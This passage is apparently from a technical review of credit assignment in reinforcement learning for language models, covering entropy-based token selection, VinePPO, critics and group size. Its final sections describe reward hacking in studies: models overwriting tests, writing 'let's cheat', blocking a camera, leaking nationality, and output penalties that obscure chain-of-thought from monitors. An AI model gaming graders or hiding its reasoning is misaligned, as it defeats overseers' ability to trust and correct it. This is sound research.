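With the weights from the three-token response, the bracket is 1.07 for both the most certain and the most uncertain token on a prompt that the model solves half the time, so the average update is no more concentrated on uncertain tokens than under uniform credit. If the model solves the prompt 10% of the time, the bracket is 1.58 for the most uncertain token and 0.56 for the most certain one. At 90%, the two values are reversed.

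So the outcome-dependent rules favour uncertain tokens on hard prompts and high-confidence tokens on easy ones, whereas the 80/20 mask favours uncertain tokens on all prompts.

Yeo and colleagues separated the two kinds of rule by training Qwen3-4B-Base with every combination of preferences for rewards and penalties. They averaged accuracy over six mathematics benchmarks.

| Where rewards concentrate | Penalties on certain tokens | Uniform penalties | Penalties on uncertain tokens |
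|---|---|---|---|
| Uncertain tokens | 31.0 | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Uniform | 26.1 | 24.5 | 22.9 |
| Certain tokens | 24.0 | 23.1 | 22.6 |

Concentrating both rewards and penalties on uncertain tokens, a milder form of the 80/20 rule, gained 0.9 points over uniform credit. Concentrating rewards on uncertain tokens but penalties on confident ones gained 6.5 points. On Qwen3-8B-Base, the gains were 3.0 and 7.2 points, respectively. The best setting therefore gives uncertain tokens more weight only for rewards, so it is doubtful that this setting works by finding the tokens that matter.

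In another variant, Yeo and colleagues replaced entropy with surprisal, the negative log-probability of the token that the model sampled, and the training reward fell to zero. The analysis above predicts trouble because surprisal depends on the sampled token. Rare tokens get extra reward in correct responses and a reduced penalty in wrong ones, so training favours them whether or not they help.

*Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) found that low-probability tokens are more common where entropy is high in small Qwen2.5 models. According to the paper, giving these tokens too much weight can make training unstable, so selecting tokens by entropy may carry some of this risk.

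### Uncertain choices and important choices

Entropy measures whether the model was unsure, not whether the choice affected the outcome. He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Where Hindsight Credit Can Reside*, express the relationship as a limit:

$$I(a_t; R \mid s_t) \le H_t.$$

The left side is the mutual information between token and reward, which measures how much knowing the token reduces uncertainty about whether the response will succeed. It can be no larger than the token's entropy. In the three-step example, the choice between methods A and B has an entropy of 0.69 and a mutual information of 0.37. An even choice between two synonyms has the same entropy but zero mutual information, so selecting tokens by entropy would treat the two choices alike. *Outcome-Grounded Advantage Reshaping for Fine-Grained Credit Assignment in Mathematical Reasoning* makes the same objection about tokens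 whose uncertainty is only stylistic.

Confident errors are harder to handle. Suppose the model picks method B with a probability of 0.99, and success rates are still 90% for A and 10% for B. The entropy is only 0.06, so the 80/20 mask would probably discard this choice, although correcting it would raise the success rate from about 11% to 90%. Even exact credit would correct it slowly, because the model rarely samples A, making the average update about a 25th of its size with an even split. Discarding the token therefore makes little difference in any one step. But if the mask always discards it, no update directly raises the probability of A, and the choice may never become uncertain enough for the mask to keep it.

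Jin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Is Not Enough*, confirmed on AIME 2024 that training on high-entropy tokens beats training on all tokens, and beats training on random selections of the same size by a wide margin. But when they trained Qwen2.5-VL-7B, a model that reads images, on problems with pictures, using all tokens gave an average of 57.1% over seven benchmarks, compared with 56.5% for the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy.

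Adding noise to the picture and measuring how much the predictions changed showed which tokens depended on it. Selection by entropy missed 41% of the fifth of tokens most affected by the noise. A model may assign high probability to a number given in the diagram, and the rest of the solution can still depend on that number. Combining entropy with sensitivity to the picture raised the average to 58.8%. The 0.6-point drop with selection by entropy is too small to show that the method does harm, but the gain seen on text was absent.

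Entropy can also be highest in the wrong part of a failed response. *ACPO* (2026) paired correct and wrong responses to the same AIME problems and marked the first real error in each wrong one. The paired responses had similar entropy until the error, after which the wrong one had higher entropy. The 80/20 rule would therefore put much of its penalty on tokens that come after the mistake.

Penalising confident tokens doesn't necessarily target the mistake either. Yeo and colleagues picked confident and uncertain stretches of 32 tokens from responses by Qwen3-4B-Base, and sampled 64 continuations from just before each one. In wrong responses, 7% of the continuations from before confident stretches succeeded, compared with 16% from before uncertain ones. They interpret the lower figure as a sign of repeated, confident failure that needs correcting. But with the success rate already at 7%, most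 of the drop happened earlier, and the confident stretch can lower the rate by at most 7 points.

In newly sampled failed responses, inserting a sentence such as "Wait, let me reconsider this step" before a confident stretch raised the success rate from 16% to 26%. The model rarely stopped to check on its own.

Experiments by He and colleagues provide evidence against moving penalties to confident tokens. In each run, they trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B only on uncertain tokens (above-average entropy) or only on confident ones (below-average entropy), taken from either correct or wrong responses. With wrong responses, the model learned about 1.5 times faster from uncertain tokens than from confident ones and reached higher accuracy on AIME 2024. With correct responses, training on confident tokens took 5.5 times as many steps to reach the same accuracy as training on uncertain ones.

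Low-entropy tokens did help early in training. He and colleagues' findings on penalties conflict with those of Yeo and colleagues, possibly because every credit in He and colleagues' runs had the same sign, so rewards and penalties could not cancel. The value gap that Cheng and colleagues measured first grew and then shrank as entropy rose, so the signal within a batch also favours uncertain tokens only up to a point.

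### Replications on other models

Yeo and colleagues also ran the 80/20 rule as a baseline. The averages below cover their six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | 80/20 | EAPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 24.5 | 24.5 | 31.0 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 26.8 | 29.7 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-4B, already trained to reason | 70.4 | 70.2 | 72.4 |
| Olmo-3-7B-Think, already trained to reason | 73.3 | 73.7 | 74.3 |

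The 80/20 rule clearly beat GRPO on only one of the four models. This doesn't contradict the original study, which found almost no gain at 8 billion parameters and its largest gains at sizes that Yeo and colleagues didn't test. On eight logic and puzzle tasks, Qwen3-4B-Base scored 33.4% with the rule and 29.8% with GRPO.

HAPO, the method He and colleagues propose, strengthens both rewards and penalties at uncertain tokens. In the same comparison, it scored within half a point of GRPO on the three Qwen models and one point below it on Olmo.

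Evidence from other model families is limited. Wang and colleagues tried Llama-3.1-8B, but it solved only about 1% of the training problems, so they first fine-tuned it on solutions from Qwen3-32B. The 80/20 rule then beat DAPO, but Wang and colleagues consider this result less convincing because both scores were very low.

Differences of a few points between single runs are not reliable in this setting. Liu and colleagues built on the same training code as Yeo and colleagues, and their GRPO scores on MiniCPM ranged from 24.7% to 34.7% depending only on which problems they sampled for training. The overall pattern in the table of reward and penalty preferences is therefore better evidence than any one number in it. On both models, concentrating penalties on certain rather than uncertain tokens gave better results under every rule for rewards.

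### Exploration and length as rival explanations

GRPO tends to reduce entropy during training. *STARE* (2026) explains that most tokens in a correct response are ones the model already considered likely, so rewarding all of them equally makes its predictions more concentrated. Penalising likely tokens in wrong responses has the opposite effect, because it spreads probability to the alternatives. Rules that reward likely tokens less and penalise them more should therefore keep the model's output more varied, even if they don't identify which tokens caused success.

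Several results fit this explanation. Wang and colleagues found that overall entropy stayed higher when they kept 20% of tokens than when they kept 10%, 50% or all of them. MCPO's lead over GRPO on MiniCPM grew from 6.5 points with one attempt per problem to 13.8 points when one success in 32 attempts counted as solving the problem. On hard problems, two responses from the EAPO model gave the same final answer 10% of the time, versus 17% for GRPO and 16% for the 80/20 rule.

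High entropy alone does not ensure a large gain in accuracy. EntropyAdv adds a bonus of $\min(\alpha H_t, |A|/\kappa)$ to each token's credit, with its own constants $\alpha$ and $\kappa$. It ended with the highest entropy of the methods that Yeo and colleagues compared, but gained less than one point over GRPO on either base model. EAPO finished with lower entropy than EntropyAdv and much higher accuracy. Accuracy may therefore depend more on where the model stays uncertain than on its average uncertainty.

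Longer responses are a simpler explanation. The 80/20 rule lengthened responses by 24% to 61% at every model size, and Yeo and colleagues found that all the entropy-based methods tended to lengthen them. Wang and colleagues also raised the length limit from 20,480 to 29,696 tokens and continued training the 32-billion-parameter model without changing how credit was assigned. Its AIME 2024 score rose from 63.5% to 68.1%.

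In MCPO's experiments, accuracy correlated closely with average answer length, at 0.87 across the ten MiniCPM runs and 0.97 across the six Qwen runs. MCPO's largest gains were over the two GRPO runs with the shortest answers, which averaged 652 and 831 tokens. Part of the gain may therefore come from avoiding a failure in which GRPO's answers become very short.

Liu and colleagues suggest that tokens sampled where the margin is small often open new reasoning steps, and that MCPO preserves these steps by penalising them less. But the margin at a prefix is the same whether the model opens a new step or finishes, so on average the smaller penalty favours neither choice.

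Yeo and colleagues tested the role of length by forcing the baseline models to continue reasoning until their responses were about as long as EAPO's. The extra text did not close the gap with EAPO, which suggests that length is not the whole explanation. However, making a model continue at test time is different from training it to use a longer response well. Neither the 80/20 study nor the MCPO study includes a length-matched baseline.

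Liu and colleagues list the comparisons that MCPO still needs: the same weighting with entropy scores, a run with random scores, a run through the same code with the weighting switched off, and a GRPO baseline of equal length. Until someone runs them, MCPO's gain of 6.55 points can't be attributed to better credit assignment.

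## Finer credit against more responses at equal cost

Even when finer credit improves training, the same compute might have helped more if used another way. The simplest alternative is to keep uniform credit and sample more responses, which also makes each update less noisy. Which option works better depends partly on which quantities are held equal in the comparison.

| Held equal | What the comparison leaves out | What it tends to favour |
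|---|---|---|
| Generated tokens | The cost of computing gradients | Larger groups, which train on everything they generate |
| Training passes | The cost of generation | Continuations, which need no gradients |
| Wall-clock time | Nothing, but the result depends on hardware and software | Whatever runs well in parallel |
| Prompts | All computation | Whatever samples most per prompt |

Generation usually takes more compute than training. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) typically assigned 64 of 80 GPUs to generation and 16 to training, in experiments totalling more than 400,000 GPU-hours. For coding agents, *Over-Defense in Coding Agents Begins at Silent Forks* (2026) reports GRPO rounds with 60 to 105 minutes of sampling and 30 to 75 minutes of updating. Containers and CPUs limited the sampling speed, so counting tokens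 would miss much of the resource use.

### Eight responses with continuations, or 368 without

Suppose VinePPO samples eight responses of ten equal steps, with nine continuations from each prefix, for a total of 720 continuations. If the continuations average half the length of a full response, they take as much generation as 360 responses. With the same total generation, uniform credit could use a group of 368 responses.

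The first example is a choice in the opening step. Half the responses start with method A, which succeeds 60% of the time, and half with method B, which succeeds 40% of the time. The update depends on how accurately the samples measure this gap of 0.2.

| Method | Outcomes observed per choice | Standard error of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform credit, 8 responses | 4 | 0.35 |
| VinePPO, 8 responses | 36 | 0.12 |
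| Uniform credit, 368 responses | 184 | 0.05 |

The larger group is more than twice as accurate as VinePPO. Only 72 of VinePPO's continuations start right after the first step, while every response in the larger group provides evidence about it. (The VinePPO figure assumes that all eight responses share one estimate of the prompt's value.)

In another example, the ninth step of one response starts from a prefix that no other response reaches. The prompt and the prefix both have a value of 0.5, and the step raises the value to 0.7, so the step's advantage is +0.2. Under uniform credit with eight responses, the standard deviation of the step's credit is 0.50. With 368 responses it is still 0.46, because the other responses only make the baseline more accurate. VinePPO reduces it to 0.23. The continuations for this step are short, and together they take only about as much compute as 2.7 full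 responses.

But the other 360 responses also contain late steps, and the same weights produce all of them. Four uniform credits on comparable decisions are about as informative as one VinePPO credit, so the larger group does about as well if just three of the other responses face a comparable decision. If we count only generated tokens, continuations from every step therefore do better only for choices that are both late and rare.

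Counting training compute hardly changes the answer, even though the group of 368 responses needs 46 times as many training passes as VinePPO. If training on a response takes a quarter as much compute as generating it, as the division of GPUs above suggests, VinePPO's total compute would be enough for a group of about 296 responses.

The comparison can come out the other way if cost is measured in wall-clock time. In Kazemnejad and colleagues' experiments, an iteration with the continuations took at most two to five times as long as a PPO iteration, so generation must have been a small part of the total time. Sampling and training on two to five times as many responses would give a group of 16 to 40, or somewhat more without a critic to train. Even with 40 responses, the standard error for the first step is 0.15, so VinePPO would be ahead.

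A developer can also generate a large group of responses and train on only some of them. *Not All Rollouts are Useful* (2025) selects a subset with widely varying rewards. In six settings, this method reached 99% of GRPO's peak performance 1.7 to 3.0 times as fast as GRPO did. Comparing VinePPO with GRPO that trains on every response may therefore overstate the training time a large group needs.

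### How much additional responses help

Khatri and colleagues measured the effect of group size more systematically than most studies have. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics and fitted a curve to its validation accuracy as compute increased. The curve's ceiling is the accuracy it approaches as compute grows without limit.

| Responses per update | Responses per prompt | Ceiling | GPU-hours to reach half the gain |
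|---|---|---|---|
| 768 | 8 | 0.585 | 2,542 |
| 768 | 16 | 0.610 | 2,542 |
| 768 | 24 | 0.590 | 3,054 |
| 768 | 32 | 0.595 | 2,936 |
| 512 | 16 | 0.605 | 2,818 |
| 2,048 | 16 | 0.645 | 10,909 |

With 768 responses per update, drawing them from many prompts or few made little difference. The ceilings show no trend with group size, and they differ by about as much as the error margin of 0.02. This is expected because, when a choice barely affects the outcome, the variance of its RLOO credit is proportional to $G/(G-1)$, where $G$ is the group size. This factor is 1.14 for eight responses and 1.03 for 32, so going from eight to 32 removes only about a tenth of the variance.

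Increasing the total number of responses per update raised the ceiling, but progress was much slower at first. Entropy fell at almost the same rate per step with 768 and 2,048 responses, so the improvement probably didn't come from more varied output. Less noise is a more likely reason, in which case finer credit could raise the ceiling too. Cheng and colleagues found that useful token-level differences grow with the sampling budget, which also suggests this.

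Other studies found that the benefit of more responses levels off. On programming problems, *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Work for Code Reasoning?* (2026) reports final accuracies of 15.6%, 15.3% and 15.4% for GRPO with 8, 12 and 16 responses per prompt. In *Contrastive Reinforced Policy Optimization via Privileged Self-Distillation* (2026), a training method for search agents scored 32.4% with 4 responses, 34.2% with 8 and 34.9% with 16. These search-agent runs had the same number of training steps, so going from 8 to 16 responses doubled the sampling for a gain of 0.7 points.

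Very small groups can also work. *It Takes Two* (Wu, Ma and colleagues, 2025) compared GRPO using two responses per prompt with GRPO using 16, on the same prompts. The smaller groups generated an eighth of the responses and took 21% of the training time, yet reached 98.1% of the larger groups' average performance. That figure includes performance the models already had before training. The smaller groups achieved about 94% of the larger groups' gain in single-attempt accuracy on average, and between 85% and 103% in the five combinations of model and training data.

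Wu and colleagues explain that noise depends on the total number of responses in a batch, and that smaller groups leave room for more prompts. This is mostly right, but $G/(G-1)$ is 2 for a pair, so the noise per response is larger than in larger groups. Pairs also produce no update when both responses succeed or both fail, which happens at least half the time. Replacing these pairs with new samples gave better results on MATH than groups of 16, in less time.

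At the other extreme, Liu, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *BroRL*, used 512 responses per prompt. They started from a 1.5-billion-parameter model whose progress had stalled after 3,000 steps of training with 16 responses per prompt, then continued training it with 16 responses per prompt in one run and 512 in another.

| | 16 responses per prompt | 512 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts per update | 512 | 128 |
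| Additional updates | 535 | 134 |
| Hours | 133.8 | 122.8 |
| Responses generated, in millions | 10.4 | 14.1 |
| Mathematics score | 62.02 | 62.85 |
| Programming score | 52.74 | 53.48 |
| Reasoning Gym score | 61.45 | 62.82 |

Larger groups did better in slightly less time, partly because generation was about twice as fast. The speedup came from reusing computation for each prompt and keeping the GPUs busier. A larger share of responses was also useful for training (62% compared with 41%) because fewer groups had identical rewards.

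Liu and colleagues also argue that training on a small group of responses can lower the probability of correct answers missing from that group. A correct answer with a probability of 1% is missing from 85% of groups of 16 responses, but from fewer than 1% of groups of 512.

The gain was small, however. At about 140 hours each, the runs differed by a third of a percentage point in single-attempt accuracy over more than 10,000 problems. The difference was statistically significant, but it can't be attributed to group size alone, because each update with the larger groups also used eight times as many responses in total. Khatri and colleagues' results suggest that the larger batch could have produced the gain. Liu and colleagues tested no group sizes between 16 and 512.

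### Tests at matched budgets

The main VinePPO experiments used eight responses for every method, so they don't show what a larger group would have achieved. The closest test is Qian and colleagues' comparison, in which sampling eight short continuations per response beat GRPO with 128 responses per prompt while using about a quarter of the sampling compute. That advantage may have come partly from replacing wrong endings. GRPO with 128 responses did worse than GRPO with 16 on three of the four averages. Ji and colleagues' trees also beat separate runs at equal sampling budgets, partly because the same budget yields more runs with trees.

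*Self-Distillation Zero* (2026) compares GRPO, at the same sampling budget, with a different kind of detailed feedback, in which the model learns from its own revised answers. GRPO averaged 51.7% on mathematics with four responses per prompt, and 50.6% with eight responses and half as many passes through the data. Doubling the total budget raised GRPO's score only to 52.3%, still below the new method. However, the revisions also give the model better text to learn from, which finer credit for existing text does not.

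Larger groups made finer feedback almost unnecessary in *Prism-GRPO* (2026), a study of robot control. The method adds a quality score so that runs with the same outcome can earn different credit. With 512 runs per update, its advantage over ordinary GRPO was largest in groups of eight and nearly disappeared in groups of 32. Large groups rarely contain only successes or only failures, so the quality score had little wasted data left to recover.

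The baseline matters as much as the budget. Khatri and colleagues raised the performance ceiling of an early version of their training method from 0.52 to 0.61 by computing the model's final layer at higher numerical precision. Removing this change from their complete method made little difference for the 8-billion-parameter model. A credit method could similarly show a large gain over ordinary GRPO but add little to a better-tuned baseline. Khatri and colleagues also found that some methods lead at small budgets but have lower ceilings, so the method that leads in a short comparison can fall behind at larger budgets.

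Zhang's survey audits how 42 papers on credit assignment report such comparisons. It records which baselines they used, whether budgets matched, what overhead the method added, and whether the paper reported uncertainty and ablations (runs with one component removed). The survey doesn't rank the methods, because their experiments differ too much. The papers also aren't a random sample, so the audit can't give rates for the whole field.

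### Critics as a cheaper alternative

A trained critic estimates the value of every prefix without generating continuations. If training the critic takes as much compute as training the model, and training on a response takes a quarter as much as generating it, then adding a critic to a group of eight responses uses as much compute as enlarging the group to between nine and ten. The critic needs extra memory, but it uses far less compute than VinePPO's 720 continuations, so even a moderately accurate critic could be the best use of compute.

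The critic in *TPPO* predicts how each token changes the odds of success. By Bayes' theorem, the true change is

$$\log\frac{V(s_{t+1})}{1-V(s_{t+1})} - \log\frac{V(s_t)}{1-V(s_t)} = \log\frac{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=1)}{P(a_t \mid s_t, R=0)}.$$

In the three-step example, 90% of successful responses and 10% of failed ones use method A. Choosing A therefore multiplies the odds of success by nine, which correctly raises the value from 0.5 to 0.9. OPPO's approximation gave only 0.64. TPPO's critic outputs one number per token, adds these numbers up along the response and converts the total into a probability of success. It learns only from final outcomes.

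| Model | GRPO, 8 responses | PPO, 8 | VAPO, 8 | TPPO, 8 | TPPO, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 35.4 | 34.6 | 32.0 | 41.6 | not tested |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 38.5 | 37.5 | 37.6 | 45.9 | 44.9 |

The scores are average percentages over seven mathematics benchmarks. TPPO scored only a point lower with one response per prompt than with eight, and well above GRPO with eight. GRPO can't learn from a single response per prompt. Both settings used 64 prompts per batch, so the single-response batches required generating an eighth as many responses, although total compute also depends on the number of updates.

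VAPO is an earlier critic-based method that trains the critic before the main run and adjusts $\lambda$ to the response's length. Khatri and colleagues note its use in training large models, but it scored below GRPO in TPPO's tests. Using a critic therefore doesn't guarantee better scores, and results may depend heavily on tuning.

TPPO's gains don't show that it identifies the steps that mattered. When different critics were trained on the same fixed model, TPPO's critic predicted the direction of changes in value correctly 52.7% of the time, compared with 50.7% for a standard critic with the same loss and about 50% for guessing. The main experiments also used $\lambda = 1$, so the gain seems to come mainly from a better baseline at each prefix, as with Liang and colleagues' critic.

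### Where each use of compute is likely to win

More responses are the better choice when the model rarely succeeds. If it solves a prompt 1% of the time, eight responses include a correct one only 8% of the time, while 368 responses do so 98% of the time. VinePPO would generate about seven correct solutions on average among its 720 continuations, but would discard them all. *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* calculates how many responses GRPO needs for its average update to reach about 95% of the size it would have with a large group: about 10 for a prompt with a 50% success rate, and about 70 for one with a 5% success rate.

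*Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) observes that sampling the same number of responses for every prompt wastes responses on easy prompts and may teach the model nothing on hard ones. This is a reason to vary the group size rather than make every group large. If moderately difficult prompts are plentiful, sampling more of them is probably better than sampling more responses to each.

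When prompts are scarce, it helps to sample more responses per prompt. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) tested groups of 4 to 32 responses per prompt on 7-billion-parameter models, and the models learned most from a given number of distinct prompts with groups of 32. When compute was the limit, small groups did better at low budgets and large groups did better at high ones. Once a group is large enough to contain both successes and failures, sampling continuations of partial responses can help the model learn more from the same prompts, particularly if memory or training time limits how many responses it can be trained on.

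Choosing where to sample continuations matters more when responses are long. Doubling the number of steps doubles the compute VinePPO uses relative to generating the responses it scores, whereas a few continuations near the end still take little compute. Long responses also share less of their text, so a larger group provides less information about any particular late choice. Continuations from a few well-chosen points are therefore likely to work better than either a much larger group or continuations from every step.

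In agent tasks, generation can require too much compute for either extra continuations or extra complete runs. Zhang's survey cites software-engineering runs that averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. Nine continuations from every turn would add about 38 million tokens per run, and each would require restoring the files and tools to their state at that turn. Extra complete runs need no such restoration but still occupy containers. Very small groups are risky in agent tasks too. In *Search-E1* (2026), reducing groups of search runs from five to three lowered the score by 0.9 points because more groups had identical outcomes. Where states recur, comparing actions across existing runs, as GiGPO does, is the natural first choice because it adds almost no compute.

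A critic is most promising when memory is available, training is long enough for it to learn from many outcomes, and each response takes a lot of compute to generate. The last condition favors a critic because it can train with only one response per prompt. But if its predictions stay close to the average reward for the prompt, GRPO provides the same baseline without a second network.

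## Whether precise credit changes the dispositions a model acquires

The comparisons so far have covered accuracy and compute on the training tasks. Training can also give a model dispositions, stable tendencies that appear beyond those tasks, such as flattering users or cheating whenever a test allows it. If the precision of credit affects these dispositions, it could matter even where accuracy stays the same.

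In principle, precise credit shouldn't change the dispositions a model acquires. RLOO's uniform credit and VinePPO's step credit are both unbiased estimates of the same policy gradient. They have the same objective and differ only in noise.

To make this precise, let $B(\theta)$ be how often the model shows some behaviour outside training, and let $\eta$ be the step size. Suppose the gradient estimate averages $\nabla J$ and has covariance $\Sigma$, which describes its noise. After one plain gradient step, the average change in the behaviour is

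$$\mathbb{E}[\Delta B] \approx \eta\,\nabla B\cdot\nabla J + \frac{\eta^2}{2}\left(\nabla J^{\top} H\, \nabla J + \mathrm{tr}(H\Sigma)\right),$$

where $H$ contains the second derivatives of $B$. Only the last term depends on the noise. If we halve the step size and take twice as many steps, the first term contributes about as much in total as before, while the noise term contributes half as much. With small enough steps, the two methods move the model along almost the same path.

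The first term also includes the drift caused by shared weights. This drift is the same for both kinds of credit, so shared weights alone are no reason to expect different dispositions.

### When noise changes where training ends

Real training takes a limited number of fairly large steps, so noise can affect the final result. Chung, Thomas and colleagues (2020) demonstrated this in *Beyond variance reduction* with bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among options with fixed rewards. They changed only the baseline, which leaves the average gradient the same.

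Chung and colleagues tested baselines on a problem whose options had rewards of 1, 0.7 and 0. They compared two baselines, one above the minimum-variance baseline and one the same distance below it, so both produced the same variance. All 15 runs with the higher baseline moved to the best option, but some runs with the lower one settled on the 0.7 option. Some runs with the minimum-variance baseline also ended on the worse option, so reducing variance doesn't always lead to a better result.

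The cause is what they call committal behaviour. When the baseline is too low, almost any choice earns positive credit, so the agent becomes more likely to repeat whatever it tried first. In a problem with two options worth 1 and 0 and a baseline of −1, between 5% and 22% of runs got stuck on the worthless option, and larger steps made this more common. *The Role of Baselines in Policy Gradient Optimization* (2023) reports that using the value as the baseline can guarantee convergence to the best policy in this kind of training.

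Uniform credit has a similar weakness within a response, because its baseline stays the same after the response has improved. In the three-step example, any harmless phrase that follows method A receives +0.4 on average, while exact credit would give it zero.

This effect may be small in language models. Chung and colleagues proved their results for the natural policy gradient, which takes much larger steps when the agent samples an unlikely option. They also saw committal behaviour with the ordinary policy gradient, but proved a convergence result that favours the ordinary gradient.

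Noise in the credit matters most when the reward doesn't favour either option. Suppose a coding model can start by reading the tests or by reading the specification, and both work equally well. Under uniform credit, chance may push the model towards the tests. It then uses that approach more and gets better at it, so starting with the tests now works better than starting with the specification. From then on, exact credit would also strengthen the habit.

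Some such accidents would still happen with exact credit. Even if the model is equally likely to choose either approach, a group of eight responses splits unevenly 73% of the time, so one approach gets more practice by chance. More precise credit should make runs with different random seeds more alike, but there is no reason to expect it to favour one approach over the other.

The Adam optimiser also weakens the argument, because the amount it rescales each weight's gradient depends on the noise. Suppose a weight has an average gradient of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. It moves at about 10% of the maximum speed, and halving the noise raises this to 20%. A weight with an average gradient of 0.1 and the same noise goes from 71% to 89%. Halving the noise doubles the first weight's speed but increases the second's by only about a quarter, so two methods with the same average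 gradient can change the weights in different proportions.

The argument doesn't apply to many finer methods, including step graders, weights that depend on the sampled token, and most entropy rules, because they change the average update. A model trained with these methods may acquire different dispositions because it is learning to do something different.

### Incidental habits and exploits

The first prediction is that precise credit would spare habits that merely accompany success. This should hold mainly for habits that arise by chance.

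The second, less welcome prediction is that precise credit might, depending on the exploit, be faster at reinforcing a model's exploitation of a flawed grader, because the exploit is the decisive step in earning the reward.

Suppose an honest solution to a programming problem passes the tests 10% of the time, while overwriting the tests always works. If the model overwrites them in 1% of responses, the value of the prompt is 0.109 and the decision to overwrite has an advantage of 0.891. Uniform credit also gives that decision 0.891 each time, because every response that contains it succeeds. The model would therefore learn this exploit hardly any faster with exact credit, though exact credit would not reinforce the unrelated comments written around it.

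Uniform credit is noisier when an exploit needs preparation. Suppose 10% of responses contain an early step that raises the chance of passing from 10% to 50%. The step has an advantage of 0.36, but uniform credit gives it +0.86 when the response passes and −0.14 when it fails. Averaging over about 31 responses with the step reduces the standard error to a quarter of 0.36. Exact credit would be 0.36 in every response. The second prediction is therefore most plausible for exploits that pay off only after several uncertain steps.

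In *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022), Turner argues that reward strengthens the kinds of thinking and acting that led to it, and doesn't automatically become a trained agent's goal. For example, when someone enjoys a pizza with friends, credit assignment might strengthen thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby". It would strengthen a desire for reward only if thoughts about reward had helped produce the decision to get pizza.

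In the original essay, Turner wrote that reward strengthens the computations that precede it. Turner later withdrew this as a general claim about policy gradients, and now writes that reward makes certain actions more likely in certain situations. The correction is consistent with uniform credit, which on average strengthens only what did better than the alternatives.

Even exact token-level credit can't distinguish motives that lead to the same token. A robot might put rubbish in a bin to tidy the room or to earn reward. If both motives produce the same action, it gets the same credit either way, and the gradient changes whichever weights made it more likely. Redwood Research's behavioral selection model likewise uses the causes and consequences of patterns of thought to predict which ones survive training. Patterns with the same consequences for reward would be equally fit, however precisely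 a method locates the decisive token.

A motive that the model writes down can receive its own credit. One of the models trained in *Reward Hacking Without Egregious Misalignment in an RL-Only Setting* (Yudelson and Ivanov, 2026) often wrote "let's cheat" before looking for an exploit. If this sentence made overwriting 90% likely in the example of overwriting tests, it would raise the value from 0.109 to 0.91. The sentence would then have an advantage of 0.80, and the overwriting itself only 0.09. Most of the reinforcement would go to the stated decision, as it also would under uniform credit when averaged over responses.

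### Withholding credit on purpose

Some methods change what a model learns by deciding which rewards may reach which tokens. *Output Supervision Can Obfuscate the Chain of Thought*, a paper from the ICLR 2026 machine learning conference, studies models that reason first and then write an output for the user. The training reward has two parts, one for completing the task and one that penalises unwanted content in the output. If $z$ is the reasoning and $y$ the output, the update for one response is

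$$(R_{\text{task}} + R_{\text{output}})\,\big(\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x) + \nabla \log \pi(y \mid x, z)\big).$$

Multiplying this out gives four terms. One of them, $R_{\text{output}}\,\nabla \log \pi(z \mid x)$, applies the output penalty to the reasoning, although the penalty's grader never reads the reasoning. The paper calls the resulting change in the reasoning feedback spillover. Its method, reward targeting, removes this term:

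| | Task reward | Output penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning tokens | Kept | Removed |
| Output tokens | Kept | Kept |

More accurate credit would not remove the term, because it reflects a real effect rather than noise. The reasoning influences the output and therefore the penalty, so exact credit for the total reward would include that effect. Reward targeting works by changing the average update.

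Spillover can also happen through shared weights, since training the output changes the same network that generates the reasoning. The paper's second method therefore uses separate models for the reasoning and the output. Each result below is an average over ten runs.

| Task | Effect of the methods |
|---|---|
| Finding an answer through a terminal | Together, they removed the spillover and kept the reward high |
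| Factoring the derivative of a polynomial | Together, they removed most of the spillover at the same reward |
| Answering questions with hints | Each one alone kept the reasoning informative but lowered the reward, and together they left the reward near zero |

The abstract describes improvements in both task performance and how well a monitor can follow the reasoning, but this description fits the first two tasks better than the third. Still, the experiments show that where credit is placed can change behaviour that no grader scores directly.

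*MONA* (Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval; Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) stops credit from passing between steps instead of between kinds of reward. A step is a complete turn, not a token. Ordinary reinforcement learning credits a step with its own reward and all later ones, but MONA credits it only with its own reward, which can include an overseer's judgement of how useful the step looks for the future.

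Farquhar and colleagues gave both methods exactly the same rewards in three environments:

- **Writing tests, then code.** A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote test cases, which a grader checked for correctness but not for coverage. It then wrote code, which had to pass those tests. With ordinary training, it learned to write easy tests and got high measured rewards, but its code did badly on separate tests. MONA produced lower measured rewards and better code. Both methods had ten runs.
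- **Loan decisions.** The model summarised an application without mentioning nationality, then decided using only the summary. Nationality predicted the correct decision perfectly, while cash flow did so 70% of the time. With ordinary training, nationality still influenced the decisions. With MONA it didn't, in any of five runs.
- **A grid game.** An agent could earn extra reward by blocking a camera before pushing boxes into a hole. It learned to do this when training looked far enough ahead, but not under MONA.

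In all three cases, the exploit needed an early step that led to reward later. Precise credit should speed up learning in such cases, and MONA prevents the model from learning the exploit by giving the early step no credit for its later effects.

In a further experiment directly relevant to Monte Carlo credit, Farquhar and colleagues replaced the overseer's judgement in the loan task with the result of letting a frozen model finish the episode. The exploit came back because the model being trained learned to use its first step to influence the frozen model's decision. VinePPO also scores steps by sampling continuations, but it samples them from the current model. If a step helps prepare an exploit, an accurate estimate of that step's consequences includes the benefit.

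MONA does not prevent exploits that need only one step, such as code that checks for the expected inputs and returns memorised answers. It can also lower performance, because the model gets no credit for good strategies that the overseer fails to recognise. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend it for current systems. Their tests measured exploits within the training tasks, not general tendencies elsewhere.

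### Misalignment after learned exploits

In a 2025 Anthropic study that did look for general tendencies, MacDiarmid and colleagues found that models that learned to exploit graders in Anthropic's own coding environments went on to behave badly on unrelated tests. Details of the training are not public, so outsiders can't tell how it assigned credit.

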